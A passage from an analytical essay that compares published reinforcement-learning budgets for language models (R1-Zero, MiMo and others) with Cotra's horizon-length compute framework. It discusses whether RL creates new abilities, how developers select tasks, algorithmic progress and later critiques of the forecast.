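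In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved only strategies that the model already had. The paper used artificial arithmetic problems, some best solved by working forwards and others by working backwards from the result. A model that had seen only forward solutions in supervised training mastered the forward problems with reinforcement learning, but made essentially no progress on the others. A model that had seen both kinds of solution became nearly perfect on both kinds of problem.

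*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a new strategy is a combination of old skills, which would make these results easier to reconcile. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time. It completes the whole task about six times in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail all 1,024 attempts allowed by pass@1024. If training on the separate steps raises each to 90%, the model completes the task about 35% of the time. Measured by pass@1024, it has gained a new ability, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

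The length of training may also matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but they were fairly easy for it, with an average success rate of 23.5% on a single attempt. In another experiment, the researchers restarted a run that seemed to have levelled off and continued it for 2,000 updates, which raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. About 86% of the amplification of the model's internal features had happened in the first 50 updates, when the model mainly learned the answer format. Its reasoning improved more slowly. A short run could therefore make reinforcement learning seem to need less training, and seem less able to produce new abilities, than it really does.

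*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes two phases in training a trillion-parameter model without supervised reasoning examples. The model first widens the range of problems it can solve, then spends much longer becoming reliable within that range. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model given more reinforcement learning could eventually overtake the starting model. Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@128 slightly, but they could run only 220 updates at that setting.

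What a model learned earlier therefore seems to determine whether a few million episodes are enough, even if reinforcement learning sometimes produces new strategies. In *rSIM* (2025), for example, Qwen2.5-0.5B showed no reasoning strategies, such as checking its own work, before training. With GRPO, its reward rose to about 0.3 and then fell abruptly to zero, while models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which did show such strategies, kept improving. Under Cotra's formula, the small model would need less compute to train because it has fewer parameters.

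### Choosing tasks that the model can already solve

Published budgets are also low because developers avoid the tasks that need the most compute. A group of attempts is wasted if every attempt fails, and a single group of eight can take 240 model calls on the simulated household tasks in *Selective Rollout*.

Developers therefore have good reason to select tasks of moderate difficulty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that, when each difficulty level had an equal budget of attempts, problems of medium difficulty gave the best average results in all three models tested. Before the second stage of training, Golubev and colleagues similarly removed software tasks that their agent had never solved.

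If the starting model completes a task once in a million attempts, a single success would cost about $40,000 at R1-Zero's price per attempt, or a fifth of the budget for that entire run. At the maximum price estimated for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, it would cost $3.5 million. No developer would include many such tasks, so their cost hardly appears in the reported totals. The totals therefore show what it costs to make a model reliable at tasks within its reach, but very little about the cost of learning long tasks that it can't yet do.

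More attempts at each task can extend that reach somewhat. At a pass rate of 3%, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 22% of the time, and a group of 32 does 62% of the time. In the AppWorld experiment, reducing the group size from 32 to eight lowered the score by 16.4 points. But the run with smaller groups used a quarter as many episodes in total, and there was no comparison at equal compute, so some of the loss could be due to less training.

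### How much better algorithms could explain

Cotra's constants describe the algorithms of 2020, and better algorithms could have reduced the number of episodes since then. Astral Codex Ten puts algorithmic progress at 200% a year, so the same compute achieves three times as much each year. Over the four and a half years between Cotra's draft and the release of R1-Zero, this compounds to a factor of about 140. Even if all of this progress had gone into reducing the number of episodes, a gap of 650 to 6,600 times would remain. The rate is for AI training in general, so it may not apply to reinforcement learning.

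Differences between reinforcement-learning algorithms seem to be small. Yue and colleagues compared six of them with the same model, data and batch size. On new problems, success on a single attempt rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. PPO, which dates from 2017, reached 26.8%, slightly better than GRPO. So an algorithm that already existed when Cotra wrote works about as well as newer ones on a modern pretrained model, at least at this small scale. Most of the gap between the prediction and the reported totals probably comes from the pretrained model and the choice of tasks.

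### How long today's episodes are

An episode of 10,000 tokens takes about 30 to 40 subjective minutes. MiMo's average episode takes 6 to 10 subjective hours, close to the 8.8-hour median of Cotra's medium band. Her long band begins at a million subjective seconds, or roughly 4 to 5 million tokens, about 30 to 50 times as long as MiMo's average episode.

AIME contestants have an average of 12 minutes per problem, so a model can spend more subjective time on one than a person would. R1-Zero's budget shows that training on such problems needs few episodes, but it is weak evidence about work whose quality becomes clear only after weeks.

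Cotra's main argument for long horizons was about learning complicated new skills over months or years, which these runs don't train directly. She imagined agents competing and cooperating in simulated worlds for several subjective years per episode. She estimated that GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of pretraining text amounted to about 3,000 subjective years of reading. At the same conversion rate, all of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning came to between 260 and 530 years, spread over 5.3 million separate attempts. None of those attempts required the model to remember what it had learned in another, except through changes to its parameters.

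### Two later judgments of the framework

The 2023 essay *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* doubted that anyone could measure horizons accurately enough for forecasting, partly because measured values of α differ widely, even in experiments by leading research teams. It considered many of these measurements probably wrong, and put the chance that data points grow in direct proportion to model size (α = 1) at more than 50%.

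The DeepSeek calculation is very sensitive to the uncertainty in α. With K = 1,700 and 37 billion parameters, α = 0.33 gives about 5 million data points, which matches R1-Zero, while α = 0.8 gives 480 billion and α = 1 gives 63 trillion. These figures exaggerate the uncertainty, because a different measured α would also come with a different K. A single total isn't enough to tell whether the horizon, the exponent or the constant is wrong.

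Replying to a comment on the essay, its author leaned towards shorter horizons because researchers had already turned many long problems into short ones. For example, people learning to run a company probably get much of their useful feedback within days, although the company's success may take years to judge. The reports since 2024 support that judgment, but they don't provide a method for dividing a new task into parts and predicting how much data each part needs.

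Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective attributes the late date of Cotra's forecast to algorithmic progress. It draws on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's later version of her model. Crox found that effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of algorithms, had grown 10.7-fold a year, while the forecasts had assumed 3.6-fold. When he put the measured growth into Davidson's model, its date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

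Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, and said she spent less time on it than on any other main component. The retrospective argues that algorithms improved more slowly on that fairly easy task than at the frontier of AI. It finds that her choice of horizons hardly affected the forecast. The shortest and longest anchors roughly offset each other, and using only the anchor for a model the size of a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would have given nearly the same date.

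This explains the error in her forecast but does not show that horizons are unimportant. Her median requirements for the short and long bands differ by a factor of 10 million. Effective compute takes about 12.6 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold growth a year, and 6.8 years at 10.7-fold. Faster growth roughly halves the delay that a long horizon would cause, but a forecaster who chose the wrong band could still be wrong by about seven years, or more if spending growth slows.
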